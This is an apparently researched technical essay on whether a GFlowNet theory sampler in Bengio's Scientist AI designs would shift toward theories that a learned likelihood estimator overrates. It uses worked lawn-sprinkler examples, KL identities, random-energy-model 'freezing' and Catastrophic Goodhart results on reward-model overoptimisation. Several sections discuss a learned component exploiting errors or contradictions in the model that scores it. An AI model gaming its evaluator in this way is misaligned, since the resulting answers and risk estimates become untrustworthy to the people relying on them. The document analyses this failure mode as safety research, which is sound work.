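# Can a theory sampler exploit errors in a learned likelihood estimator?

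## The theory sampler and the network that scores its theories

A theory sampler is a generative model that produces candidate explanations of data, each with a probability that reflects how simple the explanation is and how well it accounts for the data. Such samplers are central to the "Scientist AI" designs of computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators, who want an AI system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. Scoring a theory exactly usually takes too much computation, so a second neural network estimates part of the score. Would training the sampler against that network push it toward theories the network scores too highly?

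Suppose a household finds its lawn wet on some mornings and considers three theories: rain wets it, a sprinkler wets it, or both do. If the exact scores of these theories are in the ratio 6 to 2 to 4, a sampler that matches them perfectly will produce the sprinkler theory in one draw out of six. Now suppose the scoring network gives the sprinkler theory 20 instead of 2, perhaps because few lawns in its training data had sprinklers. A sampler that matches the new scores perfectly will produce that theory in two draws out of three, so even a well-trained sampler will reproduce the scoring network's error.

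### Bayes' rule over theories

Bayes' rule combines simplicity and fit into one number. Let $T$ stand for a theory and $D$ for the data. Then

$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(T)\,P(D \mid T)}{\sum_{T'} P(T')\,P(D \mid T')}$$

$P(T)$ is the prior, a theory's probability before anyone looks at the data. $P(D \mid T)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the theory. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the theory given the data. The denominator sums the product of prior and likelihood over every theory that the chosen language can express. This sum can't be computed for a rich language, but it is the same for all theories, so comparing two theories requires only the numerator. Below, "score" means this numerator.

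*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a prior based on an idea from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work. A theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits it takes to write the theory down. If $\ell(T)$ is that number, $P(T)$ is proportional to $2^{-\ell(T)}$. A theory ten bits longer than its rival therefore has to make the data about a thousand times more probable to reach the same posterior probability. Theories may be of any length, which keeps the language expressive. The proposal leaves open which language to count the bits in.

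The lawn example shows the trade-off between fit and length. Suppose the rain and sprinkler theories are equally long and the combined theory is one bit longer, so their priors are in the ratio 2:2:1. If their likelihoods are in the ratio 3:1:4, their scores are in the ratio 6:2:4. The combined theory fits the data best but scores lower than the rain theory because its extra bit halves its prior.

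Log-probabilities are easier to work with than products of probabilities. They are measured in nats, where one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability, and one bit of description length equals about 0.69 nats. A theory's score error $\varepsilon$ is its estimated log-likelihood minus its true log-likelihood. The network that overestimated the sprinkler theory's likelihood by a factor of ten made a score error of $\ln 10$, about 2.3 nats.

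Bengio and colleagues want the whole distribution over theories for a safety reason. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and one predicts that an action will certainly do harm while the other predicts none. A system that settled on the second theory would report no risk, whereas one that averages over both would report a risk of one half. But averaging also lets an overrated theory add some error even when it is never the most probable one, because its weight enters every answer.

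### Why the likelihood needs an estimator

The prior is cheap: count the bits. The likelihood is cheap too if a theory specifies everything that bears on the data, but theories of any scope do not. A theory about lawns and sprinklers leaves unstated whether the timer worked on a given night, whether a neighbour's hose reached over the fence, and how fast the grass dried. To get the probability of the observed mornings, one has to add up over every combination of these unstated variables, written $z$:

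$$P(D \mid T) = \sum_{z} P(D, z \mid T)$$

Statisticians call this marginalisation. Each term may be easy to compute, but with 50 unstated yes-or-no variables the sum has $2^{50}$ terms, more than a thousand trillion, which is too many to add up unless the theory's structure lets the sum be split into small pieces. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues use wet grass to make a related point. Computing the probability of wet grass given rain is simple, but computing the probability of rain given wet grass requires weighing snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other possible cause.

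The theory could instead include its own hidden variables. *AI Scientists*, Bengio's earlier blog version of the design, says that a theory would generally include an explanation for each observation in the dataset. A sampler that generated $T$ and $z$ together would need only the single term $P(D, z \mid T)$, and much of the sum would disappear. However, the sampler's output would grow with the number of observations. The post does not explain how the likelihood would be computed.

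The 2025 proposal instead uses amortised inference. Developers train a neural network in advance to approximate the results of difficult calculations, and the network then produces each answer in a single pass. Bengio and colleagues prefer this to Markov chain Monte Carlo, the classical family of sampling methods, which they regard as often slow and inaccurate because the chains have trouble moving between separate regions of high probability. The network's answers are fast but approximate, and their error varies from one theory to the next.

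### How a GFlowNet learns to sample in proportion to a score

Ordinary generative models learn from examples of what they should produce, but nobody has a dataset of theories drawn from the right posterior to train the sampler on. A GFlowNet (generative flow network) learns from a scoring function instead. Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) define it as a stochastic policy that builds an object through a sequence of steps and produces each finished object $x$ with probability proportional to a non-negative reward $R(x)$. In their example, the aim is to sample from all the lego structures that look like boats, so a policy that always built the single most boat-like one would fail.

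For theories, construction starts from an empty page, the state $s_0$. Each step adds a piece, such as a variable or a causal link, until a stop action ends the sequence at a finished theory. A trajectory $\tau$ is the list of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, with $s_n = x$. The forward policy $P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1})$ is the probability of moving from one state to the next. The backward policy $P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)$ spreads probability over the ways of undoing a step, which the method needs because the same theory can arise from its pieces in many different orders. One standard objective, the trajectory balance loss, then reads

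$$\mathcal{L}(\tau) = \left( \log \frac{Z \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1})}{R(x) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)} \right)^2$$

Here $Z$ is a single positive number that training adjusts together with the policies. Each training step samples a trajectory, looks up the reward of the theory at its end, and updates the parameters to reduce the loss.

If the loss is zero on every trajectory, the numerator always equals the denominator. When we add up both sides over all trajectories that end in a particular $x$, the left side becomes $Z$ times the total probability that the sampler produces $x$. The right side becomes $R(x)$, because the backward probabilities over all ways of dismantling $x$ sum to one. So the sampler produces $x$ with probability $R(x)/Z$, and since probabilities sum to one, $Z$ equals the sum of all rewards.

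In the lawn example, the rewards are 6 for rain, 2 for the sprinkler and 4 for both, so $Z$ is 12. The sampler can build the combined theory in two orders, rain first or sprinkler first, and the backward policy gives each order probability 1/2. A forward policy that solves the problem adds rain first with probability 2/3, then stops with probability 3/4 or adds the sprinkler with probability 1/4. If it adds the sprinkler first, it stops or adds rain with equal probability. For the trajectory from the empty theory to rain to both, the numerator is $12 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 2$ and the denominator is $4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 2$, so the loss on this trajectory is zero. The policy samples the combined theory with probability 1/3, which equals its share of the total reward, 4/12.

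If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the sampler draws each theory $T$ with its posterior probability, $P(T)P(D \mid T)/Z$, where $Z$ is the denominator of Bayes' rule. Training finds $Z$ along the way, which avoids directly computing the intractable sum over theories.

In their tutorial, Bengio and colleagues note an advantage of this arrangement. The reward is an internal function that developers can query as often as they like, so the quality of the sampler depends on the compute available for queries, and a larger network brings little risk of overfitting. They consider underfitting the real danger. This reasoning applies only to how closely the sampler matches $R$. If $R$ is inaccurate, more queries only make the sampler match the inaccurate $R$ more closely.

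### Where the learned likelihood enters the 2025 design

The Scientist AI proposed in 2025 has two learned parts. The world model is the theory sampler, which generates causal theories with probabilities that approximate the posterior. The inference machine is a neural network trained to answer questions with the average of all theories' answers, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. Bengio's earlier post had the same split, but its second network would learn only from the theory-generating one. In the 2025 version, the inference machine can train on synthetic data from the world model, mixed with real data where useful. Bengio and colleagues foresee using Scientist AI as a research tool for scientists, a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems, and an aid in building more capable AI safely.

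The argument for separating the theories from the inference machine is that describing how the world works takes far less information than answering questions about it. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page, while playing it well takes a large neural network. The laws of physics are similarly short compared with the computations that predict a molecule's properties. Under this split, the theories stay compact, and the inference machine does the difficult computation and introduces most of the approximation error.

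Section 3.5.3 of the proposal then gives that same network a second job. At scale, the theories and the observed data will each refer to only some aspects of the world, so the likelihood of the data under a theory involves the intractable sum described above. Bengio and colleagues write that in practice one may obtain the posterior "by using the inference machine itself, to estimate the likelihood". With a hat marking the estimate, the reward for the world model becomes

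$$R(T) = P(T)\,\hat{P}(D \mid T) = P(T)\,P(D \mid T)\,e^{\varepsilon(T)}$$

The sampler is now trained to match a quantity that includes the error $\varepsilon$. In the lawn example, the sprinkler's reward goes from 2 to 20 and $Z$ settles at 30. The trajectory balance loss reaches exactly zero, as it did with the correct scores, so the two cases can't be told apart from the sampler's training loss.

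The inference machine learns from synthetic data generated from the world model's theories, and the world model in turn learns from the inference machine's likelihoods. How much training the inference machine gets on a theory therefore depends partly on how often the world model already samples that theory.

A central advantage claimed for the design is convergence. The global optimum of the GFlowNet objective is the desired distribution, which is unique outside some avoidable special cases, so Bengio and colleagues expect accuracy to improve with every increase in compute. This argument is sound when the target is fixed and correct. When the likelihood is itself a network's output, both networks must converge, and the sampler may settle on the estimator's errors well before those errors are corrected. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finite compute leaves room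 for unexpected behaviour, which they propose to contain with confidence intervals and guardrails. They also predict that theories that require a lot of computation to use will tend to get too low a likelihood.

Bengio and his co-authors warn that when a world model is overconfident, an optimiser that trains inside it can find "false treasures", rewards that exist only in the model. A learned likelihood raises a related problem in the opposite direction, because errors in the inference machine can introduce errors into the world model. Their remedy for false treasures is a properly Bayesian world model that gives weight to many theories. It may not solve this problem, because the scores that determine those weights may themselves be wrong.

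Bengio and colleagues use "exploitation challenge" in the sense common in reinforcement learning, for a sampler that has found roughly the right region of theories but has not drawn enough samples there to learn its exact shape. They pair it with an exploration challenge, the risk of missing a good region altogether, and compare the sampler to a person who cannot see and must find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. In what follows, exploitation instead means a shift of the sampler's probability toward theories because their score error is high, as if the altimeter read too high in certain places and the person mapped those places as mountains.

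### The 2026 design: an Explainer proposes and the Predictor evaluates

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents a revised design centred on a single network, the Predictor $Q$. The paper came from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to pursue this line of research. The Predictor's inputs are true-or-false statements in natural language, mathematics or code. Given a context $x$ and a statement $y$, it returns a probability $Q(y \mid x)$. The target is again a Bayesian posterior, given a fixed dataset and a broad prior, such as one that favours causal models with short descriptions. An objective $J$ measures the distance from $Q$ to this target and equals zero only when $Q$ agrees with the posterior on every query.

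The Predictor can answer directly, in one pass. It can also work with a second component, the Explainer, and this is where something like a theory sampler comes back. Bengio and colleagues define the Explainer as a trained generative model that, for a given query, samples a small set of latent statements, meaning statements whose truth nobody has observed but which would help to explain the matter. It may also propose a structure over them, such as a chain or a graph. The Predictor then supplies the probabilities from which the system draws a truth value for each statement, and it answers the query given those truth values. The system repeats this $K$ times and averages:

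$$\hat{Q}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(y \mid x, z_k)$$

where $z_k$ is the $k$-th set of statements with its sampled truth values. If the query is whether the lawn will be wet on Friday, the Explainer might propose "the sprinkler runs on a timer" and "it will rain on Thursday night". The 2026 paper's own example is a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a direct guess would.

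During training, the Explainer's proposals also let the Predictor learn about facts that never appear directly in the data. Most text enters the dataset as a record that someone made a claim. Whenever a query involves such a record, the Explainer must include the truth of the claim among its latent statements. The Predictor must then assign a probability to the claim being true, and it receives the training signal through that probability. Bengio and his co-authors call the Explainer "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth", and describe $Q$ as a verifier of each statement in the argument.

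The paper is much less clear about how the Explainer learns. In the definition and the remarks that follow, it states that the Explainer is trained and what its proposals do for the Predictor, but it gives no loss function for the Explainer and does not specify whether $Q$ rewards its proposals. It later mentions a "Predictor/Explainer objective" in passing, but the objective it specifies, $J$, takes a Predictor as its argument.

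Two passages hint at how the developers might train the Explainer, though neither commits them to a method. In the first, Bengio and colleagues compare the Explainer to earlier work by Edward Hu and others, which the 2025 proposal describes as fine-tuning a language model with a GFlowNet objective so that it samples chains of thought from a posterior. An Explainer trained this way would take its reward from $Q$'s own probabilities, so the Explainer and $Q$ would again be a theory sampler and a likelihood estimator, for one query at a time. In the second, on tool use, they write that any learned component that selects tool calls should define success as improving $J$. Applied to the Explainer, that rule would reward proposals for bringing the Predictor closer to the posterior. This reward would be safer if the developers can measure that improvement without relying on $Q$, but otherwise it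 would again depend on $Q$'s estimates.

The theories that the 2025 world model samples go into the inference machine's training data as descriptions of how things are, and a theory's score affects only how often it appears. In the 2026 arrangement, $Q$ assigns a probability to each statement the Explainer proposes, so a silly proposal will mostly come out false. If $Q$'s probabilities were perfectly consistent with one another, the choice of statements would not affect the expected answer, because averaging over the truth values of any set of statements would return exactly the $Q(y \mid x)$ that a direct answer gives. The Explainer can therefore shift the expected answer only where the Predictor contradicts itself. The designers count on such shifts, since they expect a longer chain of reasoning to correct hasty direct answers. But an Explainer rewarded for the wrong thing, such as making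 $Q$ confident, could exploit those same contradictions.

### What researchers have built

Neither design exists as a working system. The closest work to the first is research by Tristan Deleu and others from 2022 and 2023. The 2025 proposal cites it as evidence that GFlowNets can generate causal models of a dataset and sample them approximately from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues note that the theories in this work were specific to one domain and short enough for a network much smaller than those of frontier AI, and that nobody has yet shown that the methods scale further. To their knowledge, neural probabilistic inference of the kind their world model needs had not been tried at frontier scale either. Their short-term plan was to build on existing language models and leave the full two-part system for later.

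The 2026 paper is a theoretical argument. Its main theorem concerns only $Q$ and bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the step that sorts raw text into facts and claims, but they do not give a complete algorithm. Their open problems include empirical validation and an efficient way to approximate the posterior, and they cite the same 2022 work on causal models as an early implementation. The Predictor would not start from a pretrained language model, though they suggest that fine-tuning one on their objective could provide some first evidence.

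As of July 2026, neither paper had reported an experiment in which a theory sampler trained on likelihoods from a neural network. Evidence about how the two behave together comes from similar systems, especially language models optimised against learned reward models.

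## How an error in the score changes which theories are sampled

Even without an experiment, a few lines of algebra show what a perfect sampler does with a faulty score. Its reward for a theory is $P(T)\,P(D \mid T)\,e^{\varepsilon(T)}$. By Bayes' rule, the first two factors equal the true posterior $P(T \mid D)$ times a constant that is the same for every theory. If $q(T)$ is the probability with which the sampler draws theory $T$, then

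$$q(T) = \frac{P(T \mid D)\,e^{\varepsilon(T)}}{M}, \qquad M = \sum_{T'} P(T' \mid D)\,e^{\varepsilon(T')}$$

$M$ is the average of $e^{\varepsilon}$ over the true posterior, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. In the lawn example $M$ is 2.5, so the sprinkler theory has probability $\tfrac{1}{6} \times 10 / 2.5 = 2/3$, as before.

The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ appears because the sampler matches the scores it receives. The trajectory balance loss has no term that rewards the sampler for finding errors.

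### What counts as exploitation

A theory gains probability if its score error is above $\ln M$ and loses probability if it is below. In the lawn example $\ln M$ is 0.92 nats, so the sprinkler theory, with an error of 2.3 nats, gains probability and the other two lose it. Only the differences between the theories' errors affect the draws. If the network overrated every theory by 50 nats, dividing by $M$ would cancel the error and the draws would follow the correct distribution. Underrating only the other two theories by a factor of ten would produce the same draws as overrating only the sprinkler theory by a factor of ten.

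Exploitation is this shift from $P(T \mid D)$ to $q(T)$. Its size is the mean score error of the theories the sampler draws, minus the mean score error under the true posterior (written $P$ here):

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\varepsilon] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[\varepsilon] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, q)$$

The equality follows from averaging $\ln (q/P) = \varepsilon - \ln M$ under $q$ and under $P$, then subtracting. KL divergences are never negative, so a perfect sampler never shifts toward underrated theories on average. The shift is zero only if every theory with nonzero posterior probability has the same error. In the lawn example, the mean error is 1.54 under $q$ and 0.38 under $P$, so the exploitation is about 1.15 nats.

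This definition lets us test for exploitation by replacing the estimator with the exact likelihood and changing nothing else. Whatever part of the problem disappears was exploitation, while several other failures would remain.

Overfitting is different from exploiting errors in the estimator, because it can happen even when the likelihood is exact. Suppose the data are 1,000 coin tosses. A theory in which the coin is fair gives them probability $2^{-1000}$. A theory that lists all the results gives them probability 1, but the list adds 1,000 bits to the theory's length, which reduces its prior by a factor of $2^{1000}$, so its overall score is no higher. If the prior penalised each listed toss by less than one bit, the list would score higher than the fair coin. The overfitted theory would still fit the data it was built on, though it would fail on new data. A theory that scores well because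 of estimator error may not fit even the original data, and an exact likelihood calculation on that data would show this.

The theory space may also not contain the true theory. If a burst pipe wets the lawn and the language cannot express pipes, the exact posterior will still concentrate on the available theory that fits least badly. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues draw a similar distinction. The posterior can be wrong because of a misspecified model, too little data or a bad prior, while the Predictor can fail to match the posterior because of too little compute. Exploiting errors in the score is a failure to match the posterior, so it can happen even when the posterior is accurate.

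Finally, a sampler can miss good theories even when every score is correct. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) states that trajectory balance guarantees sampling in proportion to reward only if the training trajectories cover all valid ones. In an example from *Avoid What You Know* (2026), where the target distribution is shaped like rings, a GFlowNet can oversample a region it already approximates well and misrepresent other regions of high probability. More training should fix this problem, but it makes the exploitation of score errors worse. An undertrained sampler may avoid an error because it never visits the overrated theory.

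### Small errors add up over the data

Suppose there are 10,000 observations and two theories. Theory A has prior $2^{-20}$ and log-likelihood −5000. Theory B has prior $2^{-30}$ and log-likelihood −5040. A's log-likelihood is 40 nats higher, and its description is ten bits shorter, which adds 6.9 nats. The true odds therefore favour A by about 47 nats, or more than $10^{20}$ to one.

Now suppose the estimator scores A correctly but overrates B by 0.01 nats on each observation. The probability it gives each observation under B is then 1% too high, which few people would notice in a test. Over 10,000 observations, this error adds 100 nats to B's score. B now leads by about 53 nats, so a perfect sampler will draw A about once in $10^{23}$ draws.

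The true difference in fit between the theories is only 0.004 nats per observation, so the estimator's error is two and a half times as large as the signal it has to measure. If both rates stay constant, the amount of data decides the outcome:

| Observations | A's true lead (nats) | Error in B's favour (nats) | Lead under the estimated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.9 | 10 | A by 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 46.9 | 100 | B by 53 |
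| 100,000 | 406.9 | 1,000 | B by 593 |

A ranks above B until roughly 1,150 observations because its description is shorter. After that, B ranks higher. Each new observation then adds 0.004 nats of support for A and 0.01 nats for B, so the sampler becomes more certain of the wrong theory as evidence accumulates. With exact scores, the same evidence would make Bayesian learning converge on the better theory.

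Errors add up in this way whenever an estimator scores observations separately. This is common in simulation-based inference, which trains neural networks on simulated data because the likelihood is too hard to compute. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes combining independent observations by multiplying their learned likelihoods, which adds their logarithms and therefore the errors in those logarithms. *STAR NRE* (2024), a paper on inference from supernova catalogues, warns that such combinations accumulate approximation errors. It cites one project that found a bias when it combined results from 1,000 objects, and another that reached 10,000 objects only after training an extra network to aggregate the estimates and correct the inaccuracy.

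An estimator could instead take in the whole dataset and return a single score. Its errors would then not necessarily grow in proportion to the number of observations. But to keep A ahead of B, it would have to estimate the difference between two scores near −5000 to within 47 nats, which is less than 1% of either score.

More training data for the estimator can help if it grows fast enough. Frazier, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation*, studied networks that learn either a posterior or a likelihood from simulations. They found that for networks that learn a posterior, the number of simulations has to grow faster than the number of observations for the inferences to stay accurate. In their example, a model of microscopic flaws in steel with 1,000 observations, intervals that should have contained the true flaw rate 80% of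 the time contained it 97% of the time when the network was trained on 1,000 simulations. With a million simulations, the figure was 80%.

The undertrained networks in that example therefore gave estimates that were too cautious, which is less worrying than overconfident ones. The example also used a single model with three adjustable parameters. A theory sampler has to compare theories of very different forms, and the estimator may have trained far more on some than on others.

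The two-theory example suggests that developers could not rule out the problem by checking that the estimator is accurate on good theories. The KL divergence from the true posterior to the sampler's distribution is $\ln M - \mathbb{E}_P[\varepsilon]$. The same formula appears in *On the accuracy of posterior recovery with neural network emulators* (2025), where it reduces, for small errors, to half the variance of $\varepsilon$ across the posterior. For A and B, half the variance is about $2 \times 10^{-17}$ nats, because B's large error is weighted by its tiny posterior probability, but the exact divergence is 53 nats.

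*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) bounds the divergence by the average absolute error across the posterior plus the absolute value of $\ln M$. The average error is tiny here, but $\ln M$ is 53, so a small average error doesn't guarantee a small divergence. A single bad theory with a large enough error can raise $M$ without affecting any average over good theories. An estimator therefore has to avoid overrating bad theories, and a rich language contains a great many of them.

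### Sampling compared with maximising

With many theories, it matters whether the system samples them in proportion to their scores or picks the highest-scoring one. Suppose $N$ theories have the same true score, and the estimator's errors on them are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A maximiser picks the theory with the largest error. The expected number of theories with an error near $x$ falls off as $N e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$, which drops to one at $x = \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, so the largest error is close to that value.

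The sampler weights a theory with error $x$ by $e^{x}$. Fewer theories have larger errors, but each carries more weight, and the product of number and weight is proportional to $e^{x - x^2/2\sigma^2}$, which peaks at $x = \sigma^2$. The sampled theories therefore have a mean error of $\sigma^2$. The sampler spreads its draws over the roughly $N e^{-\sigma^2/2}$ theories with errors near that value.

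This reasoning holds as long as some theories have errors near $\sigma^2$. Once $\sigma$ exceeds $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, the peak at $\sigma^2$ lies beyond the largest error, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The sampler then concentrates on the few theories with the largest errors, just as a maximiser does.

Physicists call this switch freezing and know it from the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced in 1980. The model describes a disordered magnet with $2^N$ configurations whose energies are independent Gaussian variables. *Generalizations of Parisi's replica symmetry breaking and overlaps in random energy models* (2024) explains that at low temperature only configurations with energies very close to the minimum contribute. *Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices* (2026) summarises freezing as a change from a massive number of configurations with typical energies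 to a small number with extreme ones.

Each theory corresponds to a configuration of the magnet, and its score error $\varepsilon$ corresponds to minus the configuration's energy divided by the temperature, so a colder magnet means a larger $\sigma$. For Gaussian errors, the logarithm of the average of $e^{k\varepsilon}$ is $k^2\sigma^2/2$. *Revisiting classical and quantum disordered systems* (2019) uses this generating function for the random energy model. The function's slope at $k = 1$ is $\sigma^2$, which is the mean error of the sampled theories.

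For a million theories the threshold is 5.26 nats:

| Spread of errors σ (nats) | Mean error of sampled theories | Error of the maximiser's choice | Theories the sampler spreads over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.3 | 607,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 10.5 | 135,000 |
| 3 | 9 | 15.8 | 11,100 |
| 4 | 16 | 21 | 335 |
| 5 | 25 | 26 | about 4 |
| 8 | about 42 | 42 | a handful |

These formulas hold in the limit of large $N$. With only a million theories, the largest error averages about $4.9\sigma$, so the values in the maximiser's column are all slightly too high, and those in the sampler's column are slightly too high from $\sigma = 4$ upward.

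At $\sigma = 1$ sampling has a clear advantage. The sampler's mean error is one nat, compared with five for the maximiser, and it still draws from more than half a million theories. If the errors are independent of the theories' predictions, averaging over that many theories will give nearly the right answers. The sampler's mean error also doesn't depend on $N$ below the threshold, whereas the maximiser's error keeps growing with $N$. But the advantage shrinks quickly as $\sigma$ grows, and by $\sigma = 5$ it has almost gone.

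Assuming equal true scores somewhat overstates the effect of errors. A theory whose true score is 20 nats worse needs an extra 20 nats of error to compete. The calculation applies to groups of theories whose true scores lie within a few nats of each other, and there may be fewer such theories as data accumulate.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Gaussian errors are rarely far from their mean. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential function. With heavy-tailed errors, the average of $e^{\varepsilon}$ is infinite, and there is no regime in which sampling raises the average error by only $\sigma^2$. Given enough theories, a single error will dominate, however small the typical error is.

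For example, suppose the probability that an error exceeds $x$ nats is $1/x^3$ for every $x$ above 1. The standard deviation is 0.87 nats. Gaussian errors with the same standard deviation would give sampled theories a mean error of 0.75 nats. But among a million errors drawn from the heavy-tailed distribution, the largest is typically near 100 nats and the next near 80. A gap of 20 nats multiplies the sampling probability by almost 500 million, so the sampler draws the single most overrated theory nearly every time, even though the standard deviation is less than one nat.

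*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result about language models trained on learned rewards. When the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point, by very rarely producing outputs with enormous rewards. This need not improve its true utility. But when true utility and the error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, loosening the constraint on how far the model can move from its starting point raises its true utility without limit.

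A simple form of the second result applies here. If true scores are Gaussian across theories with standard deviation $\tau$, and independent of the errors, then below the freezing threshold sampling raises the average true score by $\tau^2$ nats and the average error by $\sigma^2$ nats. The independence assumption is the weak point. Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice in their own setting, and here theories that overfit or refer to unfamiliar variables might easily have both low true scores and large errors.

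Kwa and colleagues also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. The log-likelihood of discrete data is bounded above by zero, because no probability exceeds one. An estimator that always outputs a valid probability therefore can't overrate theory B by more than 5,040 nats, the gap between B's true log-likelihood and zero. This rules out infinite errors but still allows errors much larger than the 47 nats that separate A from B.

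### The posterior as the solution of an optimisation problem

Sampling from a posterior sounds very different from optimising a reward, but mathematically it is a form of it. For any distribution $q$ over theories,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln P(D \mid T)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior}) = \ln P(D) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{posterior})$$

This follows from substituting Bayes' rule, $\ln P(D \mid T) = \ln P(D) + \ln P(T \mid D) - \ln P(T)$, on the left-hand side. The right-hand side is largest when $q$ is the posterior, since its KL divergence is then zero. The posterior is therefore the distribution that maximises expected log-likelihood minus the KL divergence from the prior. With a learned likelihood, the sampler's target maximises the expected *estimated* log-likelihood minus the same penalty.

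The usual objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fine-tunes a language model against a learned reward, has the same form. Kwa and colleagues write it as $\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, where $U$ is the learned reward, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. A theory sampler has the estimated log-likelihood as its reward, the prior as its starting point and $\beta = 1$. Experiments on reward models are therefore relevant to theory samplers.

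In a theory sampler, though, the reward grows with the data and the penalty does not. Dividing the objective by the number of observations $n$ turns the reward into an average per observation and gives the penalty a weight of $1/n$. With 10,000 observations, $\beta$ is effectively 0.0001. Developers who fine-tune language models can choose $\beta$, and Kwa and colleagues mention that developers often adjust it during training to keep the divergence near a target. In a theory sampler, Bayes' rule fixes $\beta$ at one before the division by $n$, unless a designer lowers the weight of the data.

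The penalty also has a different effect in the two settings. In language-model training, it keeps the model near the region where the learned reward is reasonably accurate. A prior based on description length keeps the sampler near short theories, which the estimator doesn't necessarily score accurately. In the example with A and B, the prior penalizes B by ten bits, or 6.9 nats. B's description would have to be another 77 bits longer to cancel the estimator's error.

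The identity lets us examine a claim in the 2025 Scientist AI proposal. Bengio and colleagues liken ordinary training to reward maximisation, which can converge on any one policy that locally maximises the reward, and Bayesian training to reward matching, which looks for all the ways the reward can be high. They consider matching safer, partly because the system does not commit to one interpretation of its instructions, which may contain a loophole.

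The claim holds where several theories have estimated scores within a few nats of each other, as they do for the million equal theories at $\sigma = 1$ and probably for any question with little data. A matching sampler gives little protection once the estimated scores differ by tens of nats. In the two-theory example, a maximiser never picks A and a matching sampler picks it once in $10^{23}$ draws. When the reward is the exponential of a sum over 10,000 observations, matching it is almost the same as maximising the average over those observations.

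A large dataset can thus undo the advantage. Suppose the estimator's bias per observation is constant for each theory but varies across a million comparable theories with a spread of 0.01 nats. Then $\sigma$ is $0.01n$, and the sampler freezes at about 526 observations, beyond which it behaves like a maximiser of the error.

A similar qualification applies to the "false treasures" that Bengio and colleagues attribute to maximum-likelihood training and expect a Bayesian world model to prevent. The identity shows that a Bayesian world model also results from an optimisation, with the estimator's output as the reward, so false treasures can appear earlier, in the choice of theories. If two theories are equally good and only one predicts harm, overrating the one that predicts no harm by 5 nats lowers the averaged risk from 50% to 0.7%.

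### Random and systematic errors

So far each theory has had a systematic error, which stays the same every time the calculation is repeated. Some estimators have random errors, which change with each repetition, and this helps.

Random errors that are independent across observations also add up more slowly, because they partly cancel and the spread of their sum grows with $\sqrt{n}$. If the error on each observation has mean zero and a spread of 0.01 nats, the total over 10,000 observations has a spread of 1 nat, which is small compared with the 47 nats between A and B. For a million comparable theories, $\sigma$ would reach the freezing threshold only after about 276,000 observations, compared with 526 for constant biases.

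Random error in the likelihood estimate need not change the distribution of theories that a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler converges to, provided the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated draws is exactly $P(D \mid T)$. One can get an unbiased estimate by drawing $K$ random settings of the theory's unstated variables $z$ from some distribution $r$ and averaging $P(D, z \mid T)/r(z)$. *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations* (Andrieu and Roberts, 2009) analyses samplers that use this estimate in place of the true likelihood.

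Such a sampler holds a current theory, proposes a new one and compares their scores to decide whether to move. Andrieu and Roberts compared two versions. The first makes new estimates for both theories at every step and in general samples only an approximation of the posterior, which should improve as $K$ grows. The second, which the geneticist Mark Beaumont had proposed earlier, makes a new estimate only for the proposed theory and reuses the current theory's estimate until the chain moves. It samples the exact posterior in the long run, however noisy the estimates are.

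The chain samples pairs, each consisting of a theory and the random numbers used to estimate its likelihood. It visits a pair with probability proportional to the prior, times the estimate, times the probability of those random numbers. Summing over the random numbers replaces the estimate with its average, which is the true likelihood, so the chain visits each theory with probability proportional to its prior times its true likelihood. An overestimate keeps the chain at a theory too long, but underestimates for the same theory exactly compensate.

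*Large Sample Asymptotics of the Pseudo-Marginal Method* (2018) defines the noise as the estimated log-likelihood minus the true one, which is $\varepsilon$ here. If this noise is Gaussian with variance $s^2$ and the likelihood estimate is unbiased, a fresh estimate has mean error $-s^2/2$, while the estimates the chain holds over time have mean error $+s^2/2$. The chain therefore collects overestimates but still visits every theory with the right frequency. So when the errors are random, a positive mean error among the estimates in use doesn't establish exploitation. Establishing it requires comparing how often the sampler draws each theory with how often it should.

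GFlowNets handle random noise differently. *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) showed that when the reward is random, a sufficiently large and well-trained GFlowNet draws objects with probability proportional to $\exp(\mathbb{E}[\ln R])$. This is because the loss squares a difference of logarithms. The constant that minimises the mean squared distance to a set of random numbers is their mean, so the sampler learns the mean of the log-reward.

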